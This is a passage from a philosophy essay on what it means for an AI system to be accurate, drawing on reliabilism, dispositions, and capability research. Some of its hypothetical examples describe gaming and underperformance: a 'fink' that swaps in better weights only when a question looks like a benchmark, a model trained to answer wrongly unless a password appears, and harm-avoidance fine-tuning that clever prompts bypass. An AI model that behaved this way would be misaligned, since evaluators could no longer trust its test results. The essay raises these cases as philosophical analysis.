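If Venezuela had moved its capital to Maracaibo in 2026, nothing in the model would have changed, and it would still have answered "Caracas". If the move had happened in 1990, the model would have been trained on decades of news reports, encyclopedias and schoolbooks that named Maracaibo as the capital, and it would very probably have answered "Maracaibo".

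So it is unclear whether the answer is sensitive. A common rule for judging which situations are nearest is to keep history the same until shortly before the change. This rule favours a recent move, which makes the answer insensitive. But someone who wants to know how the model came by its answer has reason to consider the earlier move instead. Baumann's difficulty therefore also arises in cases that don't involve vats.

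The answer also depends heavily on whether the process includes training. Goldman limited belief-forming processes to events inside the nervous system, though "with some hesitation", and Alston agrees that the final psychological step matters most. For the model, the final step is the calculation from question to output. With fixed weights, that calculation gives "Caracas" the same probability whatever has happened in Venezuela, so on its own it can't track the capital.

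But people also remember facts long after they learned them. Beddor (2026) explains in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* that reliabilism is a historical theory, on which a belief's causes help determine whether it is justified. A woman who read a fact years ago in a reliable book may be justified in believing it, even if she has forgotten the book. Training altered the network as reading altered her memory, so there is a good case for including training. Even Goldman's restriction does not clearly exclude it, since training takes place in the network and only the text was written elsewhere.

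I would describe the model as tracking the facts as they stood when people wrote its training text, like a clock that kept good time until it stopped. The stopped clock is a poor guide because the time changes every minute, whereas capitals rarely move. If Venezuela could not easily have moved its capital since the end of 2025, the answer "Caracas" is safe even if it isn't sensitive. The model's answer about the current finance minister may be correct and still be unsafe, because ministers often change.

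If the capital moved last month, a system with search could answer "Maracaibo" with its weights unchanged, because the move would appear in recent web pages. The system would have to run a search instead of answering from its weights, the search would have to find up-to-date pages, and the output would have to match those pages. If any of these steps failed, the system would give its old answer or a new wrong one.

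### Safety in machine learning

Vandenburgh argues that a machine learning system is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. He thinks high accuracy is not enough for this, because knowledge also requires safety.

His main example, based on work by DeGrave and colleagues, is a program that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The positive and negative X-rays in its training data came from different collections, which differed in the amount of space above the patients' shoulders. The program learned to use this difference and did very well on test images. DeGrave and colleagues then created images that combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients, and its performance fell. So even when such a program correctly diagnoses Covid, there may be a similar situation, with the same background but healthy lungs, in which it would wrongly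 give the same diagnosis.

To apply safety, we need to know which situations are similar. A situation w′ is similar to w if the distance between them, d(w, w′), is less than some limit ε. For images, the obvious distance is the average difference between corresponding pixels, but Vandenburgh shows that this can be large for similar situations and zero for very different ones. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, many pixels would be different even though little else in the world would be. If a hacker replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a Covid patient's, the distance between the two images would be zero, even though only one of the patients has Covid.

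He suggests using probability instead, so that a possibility is close if its probability, given the system's output, is above some threshold. A program that mistakes SARS for Covid can then make safe Covid diagnoses in a hospital with hardly any SARS patients. In a hospital with many, all its Covid diagnoses are unsafe, even the correct ones, because any patient diagnosed with Covid could easily have had SARS. A correct diagnosis there may still be sensitive, because if the patient had not caught Covid, he would most likely have been healthy, and the program would have classified him as healthy.

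Under this threshold, whether a diagnosis counts as safe depends on how we group the possible errors. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and the program confuses Covid with ten rare diseases, each accounting for 0.5% of its Covid diagnoses. Then 5% of its Covid diagnoses are wrong, yet no single disease is probable enough to count as close. If we group the ten together as "some other disease", the probability is 5% and every Covid diagnosis is unsafe. Vandenburgh calls his threshold plausible and does not present it as a finished definition, but it needs a rule for dividing up the possibilities.

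Safety does not require a system to use only relevant features. Vandenburgh describes a model that must determine whether x is 0 or 1. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy, where y is an irrelevant feature that is also 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if z is above 0.5. When x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3, and when x is 0, z is 0. The model is always right even though it uses y. Safety also does not require a system to withstand every possible trick. A zoo visitor can know that she is looking at a zebra even though someone could have painted a mule to look like one, as long as nobody is likely to have done so.

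### The argument that generative AI is an unsafe source

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, draws a harsher conclusion about generative AI, which includes chatbots. He grants that its answers are very probably true. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is appropriate to rely on something only if it could not easily fail.
2. Something that rarely fails may still be able to fail easily.
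3. Generative AI rarely gives false answers, but it could easily do so.
4. So generative AI is untrustworthy, and nobody gains knowledge simply by trusting it.

For the second step, Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but, because of a design flaw, comes close to failing every time. He also argues that someone can know a lottery ticket has lost by reading the result in a respected newspaper, which takes care to print the right numbers, but not by thinking only about the long odds, because a few balls could easily have fallen differently.

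Pritchard's view of the lottery conflicts with Vandenburgh's threshold. One chance in ten million is below any sensible threshold, so if closeness is only a matter of probability, "this ticket will lose" is a safe prediction. The disagreement matters for language models that pick words partly at random. Suppose a model answers a question falsely once in ten million runs. By Pritchard's standard the false answer may be close, since only a random draw separates it from the true one. A hospital would gladly accept that error rate, and I think it would be right to care more about the probability of the false answer than about its closeness.

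To support the third step, Pritchard points to hallucinations, false or invented statements that a system presents as fact. When a user objects, the system usually withdraws the statement at once. He takes this to show what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference". On this account, the system gives true answers by default because it was trained to imitate human experts, but truth is not a requirement for its answers.

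The withdrawal is weak evidence of how easily the system's first answer could have been different, because it came after the user added an objection. Hallucinations are better evidence, but they don't show that every answer is fragile. The partial-table machine gives wrong answers for a fifth of all pairs, but its answer to 27 + 58 may still be far from any gap. A language model might likewise invent references to obscure articles but never be in danger of getting the capital of Venezuela wrong. Pritchard can reply that users trust the system as a whole and can't tell which answers are fragile. That is a good reason for caution, but it makes safety depend on how broadly we describe the method.

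### Systems that search and cite

Many chatbots in use in 2026 can search the web and link to the pages they relied on. Pritchard does not discuss these systems but does allow that people can gain knowledge from generative AI if they check its outputs independently. A user who opens the linked page and confirms the claim has made such a check, so the argument against simply trusting the system no longer applies to her.

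For a user who doesn't open the link, the third step of the argument needs new support, because indifference to truth does not by itself make a source unsafe. One of Pritchard's other examples, borrowed from Jennifer Lackey, is a creationist teacher who teaches evolution well because her job requires it. He denies that she is trustworthy as a person but says her pupils can and should rely on what she tells them. The curriculum keeps her statements accurate whatever she believes. Retrieved pages could do the same for a chatbot, provided its output reliably matches them.

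Developers could add a second program that compares each claim with the cited page. If the system misreports a page 1% of the time and the checker independently misses 1% of those errors, only one claim in 10,000 is both wrong and undetected. But if the checker is a copy of the same network and misreads the same passages, the figure could stay close to one in 100. A particular system has to be tested to find out whether it is safe in this respect, because neither Pritchard's general argument nor the presence of links is enough to establish that.

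Vandenburgh warns that if fabricated stories become common enough somewhere, readers there can no longer know that a genuine story is true without further evidence. A system that searches the web faces this risk with every page it retrieves. He also thinks developers can sometimes deal with attacks by keeping attackers away from a system's inputs, but strangers write the pages that a web-searching system reads.

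Search therefore makes outputs vary with what the sources say, which helps only to the extent that the sources vary with the facts. In Harman's example, a model trained only on the first editions would correctly report that the dictator was dead. A system that searched the news that evening would find the false denials and cite them.

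## Accuracy as a disposition

Alston compared an unused thermometer to a rubber band that nobody stretches. Elasticity is a disposition, a property defined by what its bearer would do in certain conditions. Fragility is another, and a glass that sits safely on a shelf for fifty years is still fragile. If accuracy is also a disposition, much of what philosophers have worked out about dispositions should apply to the accuracy of AI systems.

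Rudolf Carnap hoped to explain disposition words such as "soluble" by observable behaviour alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives his rule: if something is put into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This rule does not determine whether a sugar lump that stays dry is soluble. Likewise, the strict summary view does not determine whether a system that nobody has questioned is accurate.

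Later philosophers filled the gap with a counterfactual. On the simple conditional analysis:

An object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C held.

For the carrying machine, C is someone entering two numbers from 0 to 99, and M is the machine printing their sum. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed this analysis, but most philosophers now think it is wrong because of three kinds of counterexample.

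### Finks, masks and mimics

C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device, which he called an electro-fink, that makes the wire live when a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would therefore conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, so by the simple analysis it is already live, even though it is dead. The device can also work in reverse and make a live wire dead just before anything touches it.

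An AI company could build a fink by giving a computer the weights of a poor network and a program that replaces them with much better ones whenever a question looks as if it comes from a benchmark. The computer would answer a tester's benchmark question correctly, but until the question was asked, it would hold nothing that could produce the answer. A reverse fink would load worse weights whenever a question concerned explosives.

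Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, considers the objection that a disposition lost because of a test should still show, since it is present when the test begins unless the loss is instantaneous. He replies that some dispositions take time to produce their effects, and losing one partway through stops the process. Language models are a good example because they produce a long answer piece by piece, so a program that changed the weights after the first sentence could spoil the rest.

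A disposition is masked when something blocks its effect without removing the disposition itself. In an example from Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird, a fragile glass wrapped in packing material would not break if struck, although nothing about the glass has changed. Suppose a developer's hidden instructions tell a language model to answer every geography question wrongly. A user asks for the capital of France and gets "Lyon". The same weights would have produced "Paris" without the instruction, so it is natural to say that the model is still accurate about geography and that the instruction masks this accuracy.

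A mimic makes something behave as if it had a disposition that it lacks. Lewis describes a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when someone hits it. The Hater of Styrofoam hears the sound, comes over and tears the dish apart, so the dish would end up broken if someone hit it, even though it isn't fragile. The AI version is an app that secretly sends each question to a person in another room, who types the reply. A tester who sees only the outputs will credit the software with the person's knowledge.

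Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis against these cases. In their view, the packed glass is disposed to break when hit *without the packing*, but not disposed to break when hit. Likewise, the instructed model would not be accurate about geography, only disposed to be accurate when the instruction is absent.

Lewis answers this kind of defence by comparing duplicates. He imagines a sorcerer who will cast a protective spell on a fragile glass if anyone hits it. An identical glass from the same production line has no protector and is plainly fragile, so the sorcerer's glass must be fragile too. Similarly, a developer can run a thousand exact copies of a network and give the instruction to only one, and it would be odd to say that this copy alone is bad at geography.

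But Lewis doesn't apply the argument to masks. He says a poison is something that kills if swallowed without its antidote, and he suspects that talk of masking is just another way of describing the same facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this fits badly with his argument from duplicates, because an unpacked duplicate of the packed glass is certainly disposed to break. For an accuracy claim, either description works if the claim states its conditions, since both imply that the model will be wrong with the instruction and right without it.

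### Lewis's repair

Lewis keeps the conditional but adds a basis. Slightly simplified, his analysis is:

x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has some intrinsic property B such that, if x underwent s and kept B for long enough, s and x's having B would together cause x to give r.

An intrinsic property is one that a thing shares with all its perfect duplicates. Lewis also requires the cause to include all of the thing's intrinsic properties that contribute to the effect, so part of a basis doesn't count as the basis.

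This deals with finks, because we now ask how a computer would do if it kept its current weights while answering. The computer with the poor weights would do badly. The one with the reverse fink would do well, so it is accurate even though it would fail the test.

Masks are harder to handle because the instructed model keeps all its weights and still prints "Lyon". Schlosser, in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, makes the same criticism and proposes a reformulation. Friend, in *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions*, replaces the single conditional with a system of equations that describes what affects what. According to *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (2021), no conditional account yet handles all the counterexamples satisfactorily.

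The hidden person is also a problem. The app's forwarding code is an intrinsic property that, together with the question, leads to a correct output. Lewis would say that some dispositions must show themselves through a direct and standard process. Fragility is one of these, so a styrofoam dish isn't fragile just because the Hater of Styrofoam tears it apart whenever he hears it struck. But other dispositions can show themselves indirectly. HIV kills by weakening the body's defences against other infections, and we still call it a lethal virus.

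Accuracy can be attributed to a whole system or only to the network inside it. A customer who only wants correct answers has no reason to object to a hidden person providing them, as long as that person continues to do so. A researcher who wants to know what the network has learned would object. The same choice arises without deception when a language model passes sums to a calculator program. The model with its calculator is accurate about long multiplication, but the model alone may not be.

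Some masks are intrinsic. If developers train a model to answer geography questions wrongly unless the question contains a password, the obstacle to correct answers is in the model's weights. Choi discusses an object that has a fragile glass's microstructure but also an inner property that would remove the microstructure at the first blow, and he denies that the object is fragile. Several philosophers disagree. On Lewis's analysis, a thing can even have two opposite dispositions at once, each with its own basis. Whichever side is right, the trained model differs from one that never learned geography, because no password would help the second model.

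### Proportions and degrees

The simple analysis has another defect that matters especially for accuracy. Whether the partial-table machine would answer correctly if asked a question depends on the question, and a plain "yes" or "no" poorly describes a machine that is right 80% of the time.

Manley and Wasserman's *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008) lists five further objections to conditional analyses. One is the problem of comparatives. We say that one glass is more fragile than another, but a conditional is simply true or false. Another concerns "Achilles' heels". A sturdy block with a single weak spot isn't fragile, even if the next blow would land on that spot. Similarly, a full-table machine with one wrong entry isn't inaccurate just because the next customer would have asked for that sum.

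They propose that an object is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of C-cases. A C-case is a fully specific scenario that settles everything causally relevant to M. One object is more disposed than another to do M if it would do M in a greater proportion of these cases.

Expected accuracy already has this form, with questions as the cases. But a fully specific scenario settles more than the question. It also settles the wording, any hidden instructions and the random draws by which a language model picks its words. Suppose that a model gets 92% of geography questions right normally and 2% when instructed to answer wrongly. If one run in a hundred includes the instruction, its accuracy over all runs is

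0.99 × 92% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 91.1%

If ninety runs in a hundred include the mask, the figure falls to 11%. The proportional account therefore handles rare masks easily, but for common ones someone has to decide whether to count the masked cases. People usually pack valuable glasses before moving them, for example, which masks the glasses' fragility but doesn't make them less fragile.

Critics object that proportions of cases make little sense when there are infinitely many cases and no agreed way to weight them. Vetter argues in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* that the cases must be maximally specific, which makes the set of them vast. This objection has less force against accuracy than against fragility, because an accuracy claim comes with a stated distribution that supplies the weights, while nobody has stated a distribution of blows for "fragile". Choosing the right distribution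 for an AI system is a separate problem.

Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, defends a similar account of what people can do. On her "success view", to have an ability is to succeed in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations. She rejects the view that having an ability means that you would succeed if you were suitably motivated, as well as possibilism, on which an ability is a restricted kind of possibility. The success view explains why abilities come in degrees and why the mere possibility of success is not enough for an ability. A machine that prints random digits could give the right answer to 27 + 58, but it would do so in very few of the relevant situations.

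Jaster's view covers both actions and things that people do without intending to, such as digesting food or reading a street sign that catches the eye. Answering a question is normally an action, so a person who deliberately gives wrong answers in a quiz may still be able to give the right ones, because we don't count the situations in which she wasn't trying when we judge her ability. To treat the instructed model the same way, we need to know what it would mean for a model to try.

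### What "trying" means for a model

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin define capability without assuming that language models have intentions. They start from what they take to be the usual view among machine learning researchers, that a model can do something if it does it reliably under some conditions. These conditions include everything around the network's core calculation, such as the wording of the question, any examples given with it and the method of picking output words.

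On that view, a model gets credit for answers that are correct by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs the correct answer without adding the numbers. Real cases are less obvious. Harding and Sharadin cite work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from crude rules, such as answering "yes" when the sentences shared enough words, and it did worse on examples designed to make those rules fail.

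So Harding and Sharadin add a condition. For a task such as adding two-digit numbers:

A model is able to do the task if and only if there are some background conditions under which it reliably succeeds across questions whenever its output is best explained by its being directed at the task.

"Trying" is their shorthand for the part after "if". They also propose a behavioural test for it. An output counts as an attempt at a task if

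1. it changes when someone changes the input in a way that matters to the task, and
2. it stays the same when someone changes the input in a way that doesn't matter.

In the example, changing 23 to 24 should change the output, but rewording "What is 23 + 34?" as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. A model told to say 57 fails the first requirement, and a model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, even when it picks 57.

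A model can attempt a task and fail. The adding machine with the disconnected carry prints 75 for 27 + 58 and 76 for 28 + 58. Its output varies with the numbers, so it passes the test for attempting addition, but it gets most sums wrong. One could also say that it succeeds at a different task, adding each column separately. Harding and Sharadin's definition depends on the *best* explanation, and they accept that behaviour alone may not settle which explanation is best, so researchers will sometimes have to look inside the model.

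They propose evaluating a model by asking it many questions under several sets of conditions, discarding the outputs that fail a preset test of whether the model was trying, and measuring how often the rest are correct. If the model succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions, it has the ability. They give no fixed threshold for "reliably", which varies with the task. For writing hate speech, a single success may be enough to worry a developer. They also warn against strong claims about a model that tries on only a narrow range of questions.

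### Testing the analysis on the adding machines

The full-table machine passes because its output changes from 85 to 86 when someone changes 27 + 58 to 28 + 58, and it gives the correct sum for every pair in the range. Its failure on larger numbers doesn't matter, because Harding and Sharadin count only changes that the system could encounter in use. They discuss a similar case in which Kevin has to tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries. His score is no evidence that he can detect forgeries if he has memorised the labels of the test vases, but they think it seems fair to say that he can if he has memorised every Ming vase there is.

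On this analysis, then, an ability needs no shared procedure, any more than truth-tracking did.

The partial-table machine is a harder case. The version that lacks every pair whose first number is 80 or more prints 0 for 85 + 20, 85 + 21 and 86 + 20. These outputs don't vary with the sum as attempts should, so the protocol discards them. All 8,000 remaining outputs are correct. The machine therefore looks as if it can add numbers from 0 to 99 perfectly but doesn't attempt a fifth of the pairs.

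Harding and Sharadin's warning about narrow ranges is little help, since 80% isn't narrow. A better response uses a remark from one of their notes, that it makes sense to report how often a model tries as well as whether it is able. Accuracy depends on both:

expected accuracy = Pr(tries) × Pr(correct, given that it tries) + Pr(doesn't try) × Pr(correct, given that it doesn't)

For this machine, that is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 80%. The last term covers lucky answers such as the 57. An ability in Harding and Sharadin's sense mostly concerns the second factor, so a system can have the ability without being accurate. Accuracy is the disposition to give correct outputs in the conditions of use, so any failure to give them counts against it, whatever the cause.

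### Prompting, fine-tuning and fair comparison

The same distinction helps in interpreting common prompting methods that improve a language model's performance. In few-shot prompting, the user puts some solved examples before the question. Harding and Sharadin think this works partly by getting the model to try the intended task rather than another. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps, which they say raises its probability of success given that it is already trying. In either case, a better score under a new prompt is evidence of an ability that the old prompt did not bring out.

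Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. Harding and Sharadin treat the result as a new model, but it can still be evidence about the old one. If a model succeeds after a tiny amount of extra training, it probably had most of the ability already. They suggest that the amount of computing needed could measure how hard the ability is to bring out.

Companies often fine-tune models on human ratings to stop them from producing harmful text. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly reduces how often a model tries to produce such text and leaves its ability to do so in place. The training changes the weights relatively little, a bit more training easily undoes it, and cleverly worded prompts bypass it. An external filter that blocked every harmful output would be a clear example of a mask. The model would keep its general ability, while the model and filter together would lack it.

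Perfect fine-tuning would be a problem for Harding and Sharadin's analysis. If no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. To address this, they borrow a condition from Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues. Some action must be practically available to the model such that, if the model tried that action, it would typically succeed. An action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out.

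Their view also affects how to compare two models. Giving both the same prompt, as Percy Liang and colleagues did in HELM, a large evaluation of language models, can be unfair because the prompt may suit one model and handicap the other. Harding and Sharadin would test each model under the conditions in which it does best. The requirement of trying is meant to rule out cheating, such as putting the answer in the prompt.

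A buyer may need to compare models under the conditions in which they will be used. Suppose model A gets 90% of a hospital's questions right with its best prompt and 70% with the form the staff use, while model B gets 85% and 82%. A is the more capable model, but B will be more accurate in this hospital unless someone changes the form. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by distinguishing general abilities from abilities in a particular deployment, where only some conditions can vary.

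### Is accuracy intrinsic?

Lewis thought that all of a thing's dispositions depend only on its intrinsic properties and the laws of nature. His example is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist with a very big brother who is neither. Anyone who picks on Willie will suffer for it, but the disposition responsible belongs to the brother. The hidden person in the app is like Willie's brother, so Lewis has good reason to say that the accuracy belongs to her.

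The two navigation networks had identical weights, but only one gave correct directions. If they differ in accuracy, then accuracy isn't intrinsic to a network and can't lie wholly in its weights. It still depends partly on them, since copies of a network behave alike and deleting the weights destroys whatever accuracy the network had.

Sydney Shoemaker described a key that can open his front door. If he changes the lock, the key loses this disposition, although nothing happens to the key. Some philosophers reply that the key's only real disposition is to open locks of a certain type, and that it keeps this one. A defender of intrinsic accuracy could likewise say that the navigation network is disposed to give directions that suit towns with a certain layout, and that both copies have this disposition. Both do, but a driver wants to know something else, namely whether the directions are right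 for the town they are in.

Jennifer McKitrick accepts that some dispositions are extrinsic. One of her examples in *The metaphysics of dispositions* is vulnerability, which a thing can have without being harmed now. A city may become vulnerable when its allies withdraw, even if nothing inside its walls changes. Her other examples include visibility and an object's weight, which is different on the Moon.

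Park (2017) objects in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* that a thing would keep its dispositions even if nothing else existed. This seems right for a glass, and for the carrying machine, which would be just as good at sums in an otherwise empty universe. It is much less plausible for a language model's accuracy about capitals. The model would still be disposed to output "Caracas", but it could not be right about Venezuela's capital because Venezuela would not exist.

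McKitrick's test, as Park reports it, requires a disposition to have a manifestation, circumstances in which it shows, a counterfactual that is true of the object, and a phrase that names it as a disposition. Accuracy has all four: correct outputs, questions from D, what the system would answer, and "disposed to answer correctly". A disposition is extrinsic if a perfect duplicate of the object could lack it. An output is correct when the system's answer, h(x), matches the correct answer, c(x). The network's weights fix h. For sums, c is the same everywhere, so perfect duplicates are equally accurate over the same range of sums. For capitals, road layouts and diagnoses, c depends on the state of the world, so perfect duplicates can differ in accuracy.

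The robust-property view can accept that accuracy isn't intrinsic to a model, since an object's weight is also real without being intrinsic. But its defenders can't say that a developer could determine a model's accuracy about the world from its parameters alone.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

In AI research, unlike in the debate about reliability, "propensity" means a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as taking risks or answering when unsure, as distinct from a capability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues propose a way to measure propensities and capabilities on similar scales.

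More capability never hurts in their model, whereas a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. Each question has an ideal band, with a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. If θ is now the strength of the propensity, the probability of success is

Pr(correct) = A × σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

The first curve rises as θ passes the lower limit, and the second falls as θ passes the upper one. The factor A scales the peak to 1. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the ordinary curve for a capability.

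One of their examples is a choice between a red pot and a blue pot of money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, a system can have a much stronger preference for red and still choose correctly. The system may be equally good at comparing numbers in both cases.

The propensity most relevant to accuracy is ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. The researchers used 360 questions, each with a passage of text. The passage contained the answer to 180 of them, and for the rest the correct response was to say that the question was unanswerable. A model would get at most half right if it always answered and exactly half if it always declined, however well it could read.

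The team first measured propensities in twelve language models, none of them among the strongest of 2026, using separate sets of easy questions so that lack of skill would not affect the results. They gave each model instructions that pushed it in one direction or the other to varying degrees. For most combinations of model and propensity, the measured value followed the instructions with a correlation of at least 0.9. The weights stayed the same, so the changes came from the instructions.

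They then trained programs to predict which of the 360 questions a model would get right. Programs given only the capabilities each question demanded scored about 0.67 to 0.69 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding how much caution or boldness each question called for raised this by a little under 0.02. On six ordinary benchmarks, adding propensities gave no clear improvement when the training data included questions from all six. When the programs had to predict results on a benchmark left out of training, the average gain was 0.019, and predictions improved for ten of the twelve models.

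These gains are small, and the close match between instructions and behaviour is partly to be expected, since these models are trained to follow instructions. One model, Llama 3.2, remained on the cautious side even when told to answer beyond its knowledge. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues can't tell whether it resisted the instruction or wasn't capable enough to follow it, which shows how hard it is to separate disposition from capability completely.

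## Which situations an accuracy claim covers

Suppose a language model correctly answers 95% of medical questions on common topics and 60% on rare ones. If w is the share of questions on common topics, then

expected accuracy = 95% × w + 60% × (1 − w)

The model scores 91.5% in a clinic where 90% of the questions concern common topics, and 77.5% in a specialist hospital where half do.

Which of two models is more accurate can depend on the mix of questions. A second model that gets 90% on common topics and 80% on rare ones would score 89% in the clinic and 85% in the hospital. So the first model is the better choice for the clinic and the second for the hospital. The two are equally accurate when 80% of the questions concern common topics.

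An accuracy figure's reference class is the set of situations it covers. Every question belongs to many reference classes, and epistemologists have argued for decades about how to choose among them.

### The generality problem

Reliabilists judge a belief by the process that produced it. But as Olsson (2011) points out in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, a particular process happens only once, so only a type of process can have a success rate. Suppose Jones reads in the local newspaper that he has won the lottery. The process that formed his belief is of the type "reading the local newspaper", which is probably a reliable way to learn such things, but it is also of the broader type "reading", which is probably not reliable enough for knowledge, given everything that people read.

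An AI system's outputs raise the same difficulty. When a system gives a child's dose for a rare disease, it is answering a medical question, a question on a rare topic and a question about children's doses, and its accuracy may be different for each. It is also answering that exact question, on which its accuracy is either 100% or 0% if it always gives the same answer.

Earl Conee and Richard Feldman made this "generality problem" a leading objection to reliabilism. Feldman argued that a solution must avoid types so narrow they have only one instance, and types so broad they lump good and bad beliefs together. He and Conee also required the choice to be principled, to fit our judgments about which beliefs are justified, and to use only ideas a reliabilist may use. They found that every proposal failed at least one requirement and concluded that reliabilist theories "look hopeless". Juan Comesaña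 replies that many rival theories face the same problem. That may help reliabilism, but the hospital still doesn't know which figure to use.

Alston answered that each process has a fundamental type, just as Jones is fundamentally a human being and only incidentally an object weighing more than ten pounds. Conee and Feldman objected that the sciences offer many such types. Recognising a face, for example, is an electrochemical, perceptual and visual process, among others. Alston's remedy was to pick the most specific type that is psychologically real. For a network with fixed weights, that type could be the whole calculation on one exact question, so accuracy would again be either 100% or 0%. Interpretability research might supply a better type, such as "sums done by carrying", but nobody has one yet for most networks.

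Mark Heller thinks the right type varies with context and that no fixed rule determines it. Critics doubt that context always singles out one type.

### The categories people naturally use

Olsson is more hopeful, because people may agree on types without anyone telling them which to use. He proposes an experiment in which two groups watch about twenty film clips of people forming beliefs, such as Wilma looking at a tree in broad daylight. One group judges whether each belief is justified, and the other judges whether the person formed it reliably. If their answers match, reliabilism fits the ordinary idea of justification. As Olsson reads Conee and Feldman, they would expect the second group to disagree among themselves. He expects both groups to agree, though in 2011 he knew of nobody who had run the experiment.

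Olsson's reason comes from research by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues. People who see a kitchen chair usually call it a chair, rather than furniture or a kitchen chair. The word "furniture" gives little information about the object, and "kitchen chair" adds almost nothing to "chair". Olsson thinks we classify ways of forming beliefs similarly. We would say that Wilma simply sees a tree, and we regard seeing as reliable.

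Suppose John sees Susan behind something that hides part of her body but not her face. Seeing is reliable, seeing someone who is partly hidden is not, and seeing someone whose face is in full view is. Under Olsson's final rule, we start with the most specific category under discussion, check whether it is reliable, and then choose the broadest category with the same verdict. In John's case, that category is "seeing".

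This rule can't help a buyer who doesn't yet know how accurate a system is in the most specific category. Even when people agree on a category, the system may not be equally accurate throughout it. Our categories reflect what is easy or hard for people, and different things may be hard for a machine. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses the example of counting the r's in "strawberry". Most people would call this an easy spelling question. But a language model receives text in chunks called tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. Someone who relied on the category "easy spelling questions" would expect nearly perfect answers and might be badly wrong.

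### Choosing the class by intended use

A more practical answer is to ask what the system is for. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines reliability as a system's ability to perform its intended function consistently, and it calls for evaluators to specify which uses are intended and which are not. By this standard, the clinic needs the 91.5% figure, and the hospital's 77.5% is irrelevant to it. The clinic's staff can record the questions they ask and test the model on a random sample of them. This approach is close to Heller's appeal to context, but it requires someone to write the context down.

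Intended use gives less guidance for a general chatbot because its developers expect it to answer almost anything. The *International AI Safety Report* says that nobody can foresee all the reliability problems of such systems.

The 91.5% figure also gives little guidance to a doctor with one unusual patient, because most of the questions behind it are nothing like hers. *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (2019) objects to the common practice of trusting individual outputs because overall accuracy is high. It proposes classifiers that identify the regions where their training data support a clear answer and abstain elsewhere. Stefan Buijsman, whose work Grote and colleagues summarise, argues that a process need only be reliable in a local range of circumstances, provided the range is wide enough to show that the match between the case and the output is not accidental.

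A narrow class of cases fits the doctor's question better but includes fewer test results. As we saw, 500 correct answers out of 500 put the 95% lower bound on expected accuracy at 99.4%. If only five of those test questions resemble hers, the lower bound for that class is 0.05^(1/5), or about 55%. She can get a higher figure only by collecting more cases like hers or by assuming that the model's results on other cases apply to them.

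### Distribution shift

Even a well-chosen class of situations can go out of date. Distribution shift occurs when the questions a system receives in use come from a different distribution than the questions used to build or test it. Grote and colleagues note that the standard mathematical guarantees about machine learning no longer apply when this happens.

If only the mix of questions changes, the clinic can calculate its new accuracy from the two figures it already has. With as many questions on rare topics as on common ones, it would be 77.5%. But the correct answers can also change. As the Covid virus mutated, many of its early symptoms became less useful for diagnosis, so the same list of symptoms might call for a different answer. The 95% figure may then be wrong, and the clinic would need new tests to replace it.

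Using a system can also cause a shift. An epidemic forecast may lead a government to impose restrictions that change the epidemic's course. Other failures come from what a network has learned. It may rely on notes in the margins of medical images, or an attacker may find changes to its input that cause serious errors but are too small for people to see.

Grote and colleagues describe robustness as stable performance across a stated range of changes. The situation determines which changes are reasonable to expect, and the consequences of errors determine how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. Calling a model robust without specifying the changes is therefore incomplete.

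### Renumbered mathematics problems

Testers can find out how widely a score applies by varying the questions while keeping the required skill the same. The best-known example is GSM-Symbolic, published by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues in 2024, which builds on GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 school word problems. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) explains that GSM8K's fixed wording and numbers make it hard to separate reasoning from memory or from sensitivity to phrasing.

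Mirzadeh's team turned 100 of these problems into templates, which, according to *LPDS* (2026), specify the steps of the solution but let names, numbers and other details vary. For example, "Mia buys 4 boxes of 6 eggs and breaks 3" might become "Omar buys 7 boxes of 12 pens and loses 5". The team made 50 variants of each problem and tested 25 models. The models did consistently worse on the variants than on the originals, and the team concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

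Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models. Because a problem and its variants share a template, the answers to them are not independent, and the analysis accounted for this. Only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh's team had reported. After the researchers accounted for the larger numbers, the drop was no longer significant in four of those eight.

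They then asked the eight models to solve the problems in other formats. The results suggested several different causes:

- The drop disappeared for phi-2 when it wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to a computer, so it may have struggled with larger numbers.
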